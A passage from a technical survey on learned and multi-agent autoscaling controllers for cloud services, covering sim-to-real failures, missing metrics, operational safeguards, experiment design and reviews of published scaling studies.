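*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) observes that most simulators assume actions take effect instantly. Two agents that each correct 60% of an error would perform well in such a simulator but fail on a cluster with a one-step delay. Khilji and colleagues note that public simulators for these problems cover queues and arriving work but leave out competition for hardware, very short bursts and irregular scheduling delays.

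#### Faults that look like changes in demand

Rare faults are hard to include in training because the operator may have few examples. KARMA's simulated cluster, for instance, relies on recorded transitions and a network trained on them, so it cannot reliably simulate a disk fault that never occurred during recording.

In *Quantifying Autoscaler Vulnerabilities*, Park (2026) measured how such faults can distort a scaling rule's output. Park ran a social-media application on six virtual machines, disturbed three of them for five minutes and calculated how much capacity the rule would set. With a utilisation target of 85%, a disk fault on one type of large machine raised the calculated capacity by over 140% compared with normal operation. A software fault raised it by 69%, because retrying and logging failed requests used extra processor time. A router fault lowered it by 16.7%, because programs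 waiting for delayed data used less processor time.

The rule relied on the highest reading in a 15-minute window, so a short fault could determine the result. A rule based on averages would probably have made smaller errors. Park tested fixed rules, but a learned agent that receives the same readings could make the same mistakes, since a disk fault and a surge both raise processor use. An agent that also observes the number of requests could learn to tell the two apart.

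#### Measured failures of learned controllers

Few published studies measure transfer failure in learned scaling, and some of their results are hard to interpret. In *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained agents to scale one simulated service under randomly drifting traffic, then tested them on five other traffic patterns. The PPO agent averaged no SLO violations under constant, periodic or steadily rising traffic, but 13.7 under bursts and 19.1 under a sudden spike. They regard these violations as a failure to generalise.

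However, the same agent already averaged 12.6 violations on its training traffic, with a standard deviation of 12.8 across five training runs. A fixed rule, which can't overfit to training traffic, also had more violations under bursts and spikes than under drifting traffic, so those patterns may be harder. A better test would compare the agent with one trained on bursts. The unit for violations is also unclear, because Zhang and colleagues define them as the number of steps in a 240-step test but report up to 989 for another algorithm.

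Khilji and colleagues found a clearer failure when they froze a published controller that normally keeps learning while it runs. In the simulator's ordinary conditions, its cost rose from 204.1 to 608.9. Under the 10-second delay, the learning version had a much lower cost than the plain threshold rule, but the frozen version had a higher one. The controller looks up its decisions in a table of learned values, which may have been poor for situations it had rarely tried. Operators who plan to freeze a policy should therefore test the frozen version, since results from a version that is still learning may not apply.

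*Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) tested a simulation-trained agent on a physical testbed of connected devices and reports that it did not transfer effectively. In *KIS-S* (2025), a PPO scaling agent did transfer without retraining, but only on one node with one graphics processor. The KIS-S simulator also ran on real graphics hardware, so the difference between simulation and deployment was smaller.

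Operators can reduce the risk by training several policies and choosing among them. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), a paper on data-centre control, proposes testing the policies on held-out scenarios in a detailed simulator or comparing them through live feedback. The chosen policy is only guaranteed to match or beat the others in the environment where the operator tests them. If every scenario leaves out start-up delay, the chosen policy may be the one that relies most on replicas starting instantly.

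### Unfamiliar loads, missing metrics and new partners

An agent can also fail because the application changes after training. Suppose a front end used to make one database call per request, and a software update raises that to two. A surge of 100 requests a second now adds 200 database calls a second instead of 100, so a database agent that predicts load from front-end traffic will add too little capacity. EAGLE's tests on unseen networks show that a policy can sometimes handle new links, but each change still needs its own test.

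Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TwinLoop*, note that multi-agent policies often need a lot of trial and error to recover when conditions change. Their system, designed for vehicles that send computing tasks to nearby servers, moves much of that trial and error into a simulator. When conditions change, it recreates the current state in the simulator, trains the latest policies further and sends the improved versions back to the agents. This helps only if the simulator reflects the change, such as the second database call.

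#### Missing metrics

The standard horizontal autoscaler has explicit rules for missing data. When scaling up, it assumes that a pod without a reading uses nothing, and when scaling down, it assumes that the pod is at its target. If three of four replicas report 90% against a target of 60% and the fourth reports nothing, the autoscaler counts the fourth as zero and gets an average of 67.5%, so it requests five replicas instead of six.

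A neural network has no such rule unless its designers add one. If the monitoring program replaces a missing reading with zero, the policy may treat a busy service as idle and remove replicas. An extra input that marks missing readings can prevent this if training includes examples of them.

Scaling to zero makes a missing metric more serious. Since version 1.37, Kubernetes has by default let the horizontal autoscaler remove a service's last replica if the autoscaler uses an outside measurement such as queue length (Kubernetes, 2026). Processor use can't trigger a restart, because no pod is left to measure. If the outside measurement also disappears, the service stays at zero until someone restores the metric or adds a replica by hand. The autoscaler's status then shows that scaling is inactive and why, and an operator can set an alert based on that status.

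#### A replaced partner

Agents that cooperate well may depend on each other's habits. In the two-agent example, one trained team might earn 10 because its replica agent always acts and its CPU agent always holds. Another might earn 8 with the opposite arrangement. If an operator combines agents from the two teams, the results are much worse:

| | CPU agent from the 10-point team | CPU agent from the 8-point team |
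|---|---|---|
| **Replica agent from the 10-point team** | 10 | −6 |
| **Replica agent from the 8-point team** | 0 | 8 |

Every agent in the table did well with its original partner, so its earlier score is a poor guide to how it will do with a new one. The agents in the SIMPPO study that trained alone and then ran together failed in a related way, but they had never trained with a partner. An agent trained with a different partner could do even worse, because it may rely on help that the new partner doesn't give.

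#### How to tell these failures apart

All these failures can slow responses or waste capacity, so response times alone won't identify the cause. Other measurements and a few simple tests can narrow it down:

| Failure | Likely sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Double correction | Capacity repeatedly overshoots and undershoots | Pause one controller and check whether the swings shrink |
| A fault missing from the simulator | Processor use changes but the request rate doesn't | Inject the fault on a test cluster |
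| Unfamiliar load or links | Measurements, or calls per request, fall outside the training range | Replay recent traffic in an updated simulator |
| Missing metrics | Readings stop changing or have old timestamps | Disconnect a metric on a test cluster |
| A replaced partner | Results worsen straight after the replacement, with similar traffic | Restore the old policy |

### Safeguards and their costs

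Operators can limit the damage with rules that check, delay or replace the agents' actions:

| Safeguard | Main failure it limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each change | Large swings or one very bad decision | Slower response to a genuine surge |
| Cooldown period | Repeated corrections before earlier ones take effect | Slower response, or capacity kept for longer |
| Check on total capacity | Requests that together overload a node | Some capacity held in reserve |
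| Fallback to a threshold rule | Missing metrics or unfamiliar conditions | Loss of any advantage from learning |
| Gradual rollout | Simulator errors and incompatible partners | Longer period before the full benefit |

A cap can slow scaling considerably. By default, the horizontal autoscaler may double the number of replicas or add four every 15 seconds, whichever is more. Going from two replicas to 40 takes four changes, the last of them 45 seconds after the first. With a cap of one replica per 15 seconds, the same increase would take more than nine minutes. A cap also doesn't stabilise an unstable pair of agents. Small errors still grow until the cap takes effect, and the swings then continue at a limited size. To remove the swings, each agent must correct a smaller fraction of the error.

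Cooldowns address the delay itself. If both agents in the delayed example acted only every second step, each correction would show in the measurements before the next one. The error would shrink to a fifth of its size each time they acted, as it does without delay. However, the agents would take longer to respond to a surge that began just after they acted.

Many systems avoid this problem during surges by delaying only the removal of capacity. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes how Google's Autopilot adds tasks immediately but removes them later and gradually. Autopilot also postpones small changes, because adding even one server to a distributed cache can make it move a lot of stored data. Delaying removal uses extra capacity, however. If a short surge needs six extra replicas, keeping them for another five minutes uses 30 replica-minutes.

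Double correction can overload a node even if each agent's request is reasonable. A check on total capacity would compare the combined requests with the node's free capacity and approve only those that fit. In the two-agent example, it would prevent the −6, and the team would earn 10 or 8 depending on which request was approved. *Predictive Autoscaling in Cloud-Native and Federated Cloud-Edge Computing Environments* (2026) calls for this kind of arbitration between autoscalers that change the same service. The check has to count resizes and replicas that are still pending. It also needs a margin for measurement error, which leaves some hardware unused. If the node has plenty of room, the check will still let both agents act when one would be enough.

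A fallback rule needs its own reliable measurements. Switching from a learned policy to a processor-use threshold doesn't help if processor use is the missing metric, and Park's results show that faults can mislead fixed rules too. Switching only one agent can also cause problems, because its partners then face an unfamiliar policy. Agents that scale the same service should usually switch together and stay with the fallback long enough to avoid switching back and forth.

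An operator can start a gradual rollout by recording the agents' proposed actions without applying them, as the Vertical Pod Autoscaler's "Off" mode allows. This reveals absurd recommendations at no risk to the service, but not how the agents affect each other, because none of their actions take effect. The next stage might apply the policies to a few services. Success there doesn't guarantee success at the following stage. For example, one agent that corrects 60% of an error is stable with a one-step delay, but adding the second agent makes the pair unstable. Each stage has to run long enough to include surges, and the operator needs a quick way to restore the previous set of policies.

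None of these safeguards shows that the joint policy is good. A team that always earns 8 when it could earn 10 would pass every check, and so might a team that earns 0 because both agents hold. Safeguards can also hide a bad policy by blocking its worst decisions, so operators should record how often the safeguards intervene. If a capacity check rejects half of the agents' requests, much of the cluster's stability comes from the check, and a simple threshold rule with the same check might do just as well.

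## Comparing several agents with one controller or a fixed rule

If a threshold rule with a capacity check does as well as a team of learned agents, an operator has little reason to train the team. If the team does better, the cause may be better measurements, more training or an engineer's built-in rules rather than the number of agents. Most scaling studies change several of these other factors at once.

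### An experiment that isolates the number of agents

In KARMA's comparison, a team could probably change more services per step than a single agent could. A fair experiment would let every controller change every service at every step. It would train all the learners on the same reward and compare at least five controllers:

| Controller | Measurements it uses | How it is prepared |
|---|---|---|
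| Tuned rule | Each service's own | Search for the best thresholds on the training traffic |
| One learner | All services' | Train one policy on the team reward |
| Independent agents | All services' | Train each agent as if the others were part of its environment |
| Jointly trained agents | All services' | Train with a central critic |
| Jointly trained agents, local | Each service's own | Train with a central critic |

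The most important comparison is between the one learner and the jointly trained agents that use all the measurements. They have the same information and the same actions, so if the agents consistently did better, the advantage would have to come from dividing the decision among them. The gap between the last two rows measures how much worse the agents do with only local information, which is all that many real teams would have.

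A single controller needs careful design, because a network with a separate output for each service is almost a team of agents if each output chooses at random from its own probabilities. In the two-agent example, such a controller could get stuck at 8, as two agents can. It avoids this if it chooses in sequence, with the replica decision as an input to the CPU decision. It can then learn to hold the CPU limit after adding a replica and to raise it otherwise. Adding a replica then leads to 10 rather than 8, so the controller learns to add one.

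The same algorithm can behave differently with one controller than with several agents. Suppose an update makes each of 12 recorded actions 5% more probable. With one controller, PPO clips the change in the joint action, which becomes $1.05^{12} \approx 1.8$ times as probable, well above the usual limit of 1.2. If each agent has its own clip, all 12 changes are within the limit. The experiment should therefore give each method the same number of tuning trials instead of the same settings.

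Equal training is also hard to define, because 12 agents that share a network get 12 training examples from each simulated step, while a central learner gets one. Researchers could give every method the same number of simulated steps and also report the computing time. Any expert knowledge, such as KARMA's hard limits on actions, should be built into all the learners or none.

The supposed advantage of several agents grows with the number of services, so the experiment should be run at several sizes, for example with 4, 12 and 50 services. It should also include traffic patterns that none of the controllers was trained or tuned on.

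### Chance, weak baselines and selective metrics

The remaining requirements concern how to measure the results. Two 2026 studies of single learning controllers, by Zhang and colleagues and by Khilji and colleagues, set out evaluation protocols that apply equally well to teams of agents.

#### Differences between training runs

Training the same algorithm twice can produce very different policies, because the starting parameters and the exploration are random. Zhang and colleagues trained six algorithms five times each to scale one simulated service. TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions, averaged 452 SLO violations under periodic traffic, with a standard deviation of 413. Its reported costs and violations are consistent with three runs that stayed at one replica and two that stayed at the maximum of ten, so the average describes none of them. A single run could have produced either extreme.

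Karastoyanov (2026) ran a similar test on virtual machines, training one PPO agent to choose their sizes, with five training runs for each of three reward designs. The test simulated ten machines using data from Alibaba's cloud. With the best design, a unified reward, the agent violated the service agreement 1.1% of the time on average, compared with 2.43% for a threshold rule, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

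The standard deviation across those five runs was 2.11 percentage points, almost twice the average. Violation rates can't be negative, so a spread that large means one run was much worse than the rest. One run near 4.9% and four near 0.2% would fit the figures. In that case, the trained agents would have easily beaten the rule in four runs and had twice its violation rate in the fifth. If the true difference is as large as the measured one, researchers would need more than 20 runs for an 80% chance of detecting it.

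Karastoyanov concludes that the design of the reward affected compliance more than the learning algorithm did. The two other designs, which treated resource dimensions separately, became unstable when memory was nearly full. The evidence covers only one agent, so it can't show whether several would do better. But because the reward matters this much, a comparison between one agent and several has to use the same reward for both. Otherwise, the change of reward could easily hide the effect of adding agents or be mistaken for it.

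When agents are trained as a team, each training run counts as one result. Twelve agents trained together five times give five independent results, not 60, because the agents in each run depend on each other. Repeated tests of one trained team, such as MARLISE's 20 repetitions, measure variation in traffic and hardware but not in training.

#### Baselines that are easy to beat

Khilji and colleagues re-tested a learned autoscaler for a single service that Rossi and others published in 2019. When measurements were ten seconds old, the autoscaler's cost was 965 units lower than that of the threshold rule supplied with its simulator, but only 23 units lower than that of a rule that followed the Kubernetes specification. The Kubernetes rule had a lower cost than the autoscaler in the three other conditions: normal operation, occasional very long requests and corrupted readings.

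They also tried eight combinations of the rule's utilisation target and its wait before scaling down. The learned controller's lead under delay never exceeded 62, and the rule won at every target of 60% or more. So most of the original lead arose because the supplied rule was weak.

A rule described as "calibrated" may not be well tuned. Zhang and colleagues used a fixed 70% target, and the rule had the lowest cost on all six traffic patterns among the methods that kept violations reasonably low. Under bursts, the PPO agent had 54% fewer violations than the rule but cost 24% more. A target of about 56% would have raised the rule's cost by roughly the same amount and probably prevented some violations. Without testing the rule at that target, it's hard to say whether the agent anticipated the bursts or simply kept more replicas.

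#### Measures that hide a cost

The cost function in the study by Khilji and colleagues gave 90% of the weight to performance, 9% to resources and 1% to the number of changes. In normal operation, the learned controller made about 1,500 changes in each test window, while the threshold rule made 56. At a weight of 1%, this difference had little effect on the cost. Raising the weight to 30% made the threshold rule's lead over the learned controller nearly five times as large.

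For a team of agents, the results should list SLO violations, resource cost, number of changes, periods of overload and conflicting actions separately.

Researchers should also choose the test conditions before they see any results, because choosing them afterwards can let them support either conclusion. Khilji and colleagues chose theirs beforehand when they tested Decima, a learned scheduler for data-processing jobs. At their main delay setting, Decima beat a fixed division of the machines in all 30 paired runs. At a quarter of that delay, the fixed division did better in 24 of the 30.

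### Strong alternatives with one learner

#### HGraphScale

*HGraphScale* describes a single policy, although its graph network resembles those in some multi-agent systems. The network has three layers, for physical machines, virtual machines and containers. Information passes upwards from the physical machines, so the features of each container reflect the hardware beneath it. One small network then gives every container a priority and selects the container with the highest, and another sets how much processor capacity to add to it or remove from it. If the virtual machine has too little room for the full increase, the system creates another container for the remainder.

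HGraphScale applies the same functions to every container, so its network can handle a changing number of them. This weakens a common argument for using several agents, that a central controller must be rebuilt whenever a service is added.

The tests simulated five applications with 11 to 30 services, under three real traffic records and a budget of $200 a day. HGraphScale stayed within budget in all 15 scenarios. The paper reports response times 37% to 80% lower than those of a rule with thresholds at 60% and 80% processor use, but its results include a reduction of only 11% in one scenario with 30 services and 21% in another. The rule also stayed within budget, and a lower threshold might have made it faster if there was money left over.

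The paper's closest comparison of one policy with several is between HGraphScale and DRPC, which has a separate unit for each service. HGraphScale was faster in 14 of the 15 scenarios, and DRPC exceeded the budget in seven. However, DRPC's units learn by imitating a central policy, and DRPC was not designed to save money. It also lacks HGraphScale's information about which machine hosts each container, so the result is better evidence for the value of that information than for using one controller.

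Some of the leads over DRPC are also small, at 0.6%, 3% and 4%. The paper doesn't report repeated training, and its budget tests suggest that differences of a few per cent may be noise. Extra money shouldn't slow an application down, but HGraphScale was 7% faster with a $150 budget than with $200 in one scenario, and 7% slower with $250 than with $200 in another. The paper also gives identical response times for five of the six methods in two scenarios with different traffic, which looks like a copying error.

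#### AWARE

*AWARE* (Qiu, Mao and colleagues, 2023) describes the learned scaler that later served as a baseline for KARMA. Each application has one agent, which sets the number of replicas and the processor and memory limits together.

AWARE's main contribution was to make training less harmful to live services. In the first 100 training episodes, an ordinary learned agent caused 56 times as many SLO violations as the standard Kubernetes autoscalers, and it took about 400 episodes to outperform them. At first, AWARE lets those autoscalers manage the application while the agent learns from their recorded decisions, which cut violations during training by a factor of 16.9. A second network summarises an application's past behaviour in a short list of numbers, which helped agents adapt to new applications 5.5 times faster than agents that only reused old parameters.

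The tests used 1,000 synthetic applications on 11 machines, with 200 held back for evaluation. For each workload, Qiu and colleagues set the rule's threshold to the highest processor use at which the application still met its SLO, so the baseline was fairly strong. They didn't test whether several agents could manage one application better.

#### Autothrottle

*Autothrottle* combines a small central learner with a fixed local rule for each service. The local rule adjusts the service's processor limit about once a second to keep its "throttle ratio" near a target. This ratio is the share of scheduling periods in which the service uses up its allowance. The rule raises the limit when throttling is well above the target and quickly reverses cuts that turn out to be too deep.

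Once a minute, the central learner chooses new targets based on the number of requests per second. It is a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning that considers only the immediate result of each choice. Choosing among nine possible targets for each service in a 28-service application would give $9^{28}$, or about $5 \times 10^{26}$, combinations to score. The system reduces this to 81 by dividing the services into two groups and setting one target for each group.

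Grouping the services loses surprisingly little. In a manual search for the best targets on a social-network application, the application needed 70.8 processor cores with one target for all services, 55.9 with two targets, 55.1 with three and 54.7 with four. At least under this steady traffic, nearly all the benefit of treating services differently came from adding a second group.

The researchers tested the full system on real clusters with applications of 17, 28 and 68 services. They compared it with two versions of a threshold rule, searching for the best threshold for each application and traffic pattern. The system used 12% to 26% fewer processor cores than the better version on the two larger applications. On the smallest, where a typical request passes through three services, it used 1% to 7% fewer.

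In a 21-day test on the social-network application, the central learner broke the hourly SLO five times, compared with 71 times for the rule. It also used 12.1 fewer cores on average. The researchers tuned the rule for 24 person-hours on the first day and then left it unchanged, while the learner kept adapting. Retuning the rule every few days might have narrowed the gap.

Centralisation doesn't guarantee good results either. Sinan, a central system that predicts whether an allocation will break the SLO, used 105 to 163 cores on the social-network application because its prediction errors led it to allocate far too much. The better threshold rule used 67 to 116 cores.

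### Separate agents and joint control on an edge device

Sedlak, Furutanpey and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Autoscaling of Processing Services*, tested both kinds of control on the same hardware. Two video services, one for recognising objects and one for reading QR codes, shared a device with eight processor cores. A controller could change how many cores each service used, its video resolution, and the size of the object-recognition model. It acted every five seconds for 50 steps, and each method had ten runs.

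The score is the share of each target that the services reached, with no credit for exceeding a target:

| Method | Control | Score | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical optimiser | Joint | 0.868 | 1.2 s |
| Q-learning networks | One for each service | 0.753 | 0.06 s |
| Active inference with neural networks | Joint | 0.724 | 2.8 s |
| Active inference | Joint | 0.704 | 1.7 s |

In active inference, an agent maintains a model of its environment and acts partly to reduce its uncertainty. The separate Q-learning networks did better than both joint methods but worse than the numerical optimiser, so the results don't favour either kind of control overall.

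The methods also differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the number of agents. The Q-learning networks trained in a simulator beforehand, while the optimiser learned during the test. The optimiser could choose any fraction of a core, but the simpler active-inference agent could change only one setting per service at each step. Sedlak and colleagues also averaged the scores over the last ten steps, which leaves out the optimiser's first 20 steps, when it chose settings at random. An operator would have to run the services through those steps too. The researchers didn't test a threshold rule.

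### How the scaling studies compare

None of these studies meets all the conditions of the experiment described above:

| Study | Test system | Learning agents | Compares one learner with several? | Rule used as a baseline | Repeated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KARMA | Real, one worker node | 4 | Yes, but with unequal actions | Standard autoscaler | Not shown; ten evaluations |
| MARLISE | Real, two small computers | 2 to 4 | No | Fixed thresholds | No; 20 evaluations |
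| SIMPPO | Real, 4 to 20 worker machines | Up to 120 | Only with agents running alone | Fixed thresholds | Unclear |
| Fang and Gao | Simulation | Not stated | Not clearly | None | Not stated |
| AWARE, by Qiu and colleagues | Real, 11 machines | One per application | No | Tuned for each workload | Yes, 100 tests |
| *Autothrottle* | Real, 160 and 512 cores | 1, with local rules | No | Tuned for each application and traffic pattern | Unclear |
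| *HGraphScale* | Simulation | 1 | Partly, through DRPC | Fixed thresholds | None reported |
| Sedlak and colleagues | Real, one device | 1 or 2 | Yes, but with different methods | None | Ten runs |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulation | 1 | No | One 70% target | Five per algorithm |
| Karastoyanov | Simulation | 1 | No | Threshold | Five per reward |

Most of the studies that compare against carefully tuned rules or repeat training several times involve one learner. The multi-agent studies generally use weaker baselines, so their reported gains aren't directly comparable with those of Autothrottle.

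### What operators use in production

Khilji and colleagues observe that production systems still rely mainly on hand-tuned rules. Google's Autopilot works mainly from recent usage statistics. According to Qiu and colleagues, it also uses a bandit to choose the variant of its rule that would have worked best for each job in the past. Learning therefore has a limited role in Autopilot, much as it does in Autothrottle.

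Khilji and colleagues also state that reinforcement learning is not used at scale in production for this kind of work, despite more than a decade of research. Sedlak and colleagues say something similar about large providers, but the two papers share two authors, so they aren't independent evidence. DeepScaling, a 2022 system for large production clusters, may be an exception, since Zhang and colleagues list it among the applications of deep reinforcement learning. None of these accounts mentions a production cluster run by several learning agents.

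Operators may reasonably avoid a controller that is hard to inspect, even if it would save some money, so limited use of these methods doesn't prove that they fail.

### The case for several agents

The usual argument for using several agents is scale, but its strength depends on how the central controller is designed. HGraphScale changes one container every three minutes, so adjusting 30 services once each would take 90 minutes. Thirty agents could adjust them all in one step, but so could a single neural network with 30 outputs if it received every measurement in time. Separate agents therefore have the greatest advantage when collecting those measurements in one place takes a lot of time or resources.

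Separate ownership is a better reason to use several agents. Different customers won't normally share their measurements, and teams within one company may release software on different schedules. A team with its own agent can replace it without asking everyone else to retrain a common network, although the other agents may still have to adapt. This independence could be worth a small loss of performance. An operator could decide in advance how much loss is acceptable, perhaps 2% higher cost, and test whether the agents stay within that limit.

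Local control also limits the damage from a failure, since a failed agent directly affects only its own service. But the local controllers don't have to learn. In a test of *Autothrottle*, the targets stayed fixed for an hour while the load varied around 300 requests per second. The local rules alone kept the application within its SLO at loads from 150 to 450, so they could probably manage for a while if the central learner failed.

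### The case for one controller

A single controller has no teammates to share credit with, but this only partly solves the credit-assignment problem. If one network changes 12 services at once and receives one reward, training must still determine which changes helped. Making one change at a time, as HGraphScale does, removes this problem within each step but slows the controller's response.

A single controller avoids the problems caused by separate learners adapting to each other. Each update changes all its outputs together, and nobody has to combine policies trained alongside different agents.

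A single controller can also make trade-offs directly. Sedlak and colleagues tested an optimiser that chooses all the settings together while keeping the two services within a total of eight cores. It can move half a core from the QR reader to object recognition in one decision. Two separate agents would need to learn when to give up cores to each other, or rely on an outside check to reject requests that exceed the limit. A shared spending limit poses the same problem, since an agent that observes only its own service can't tell how much the others have spent.
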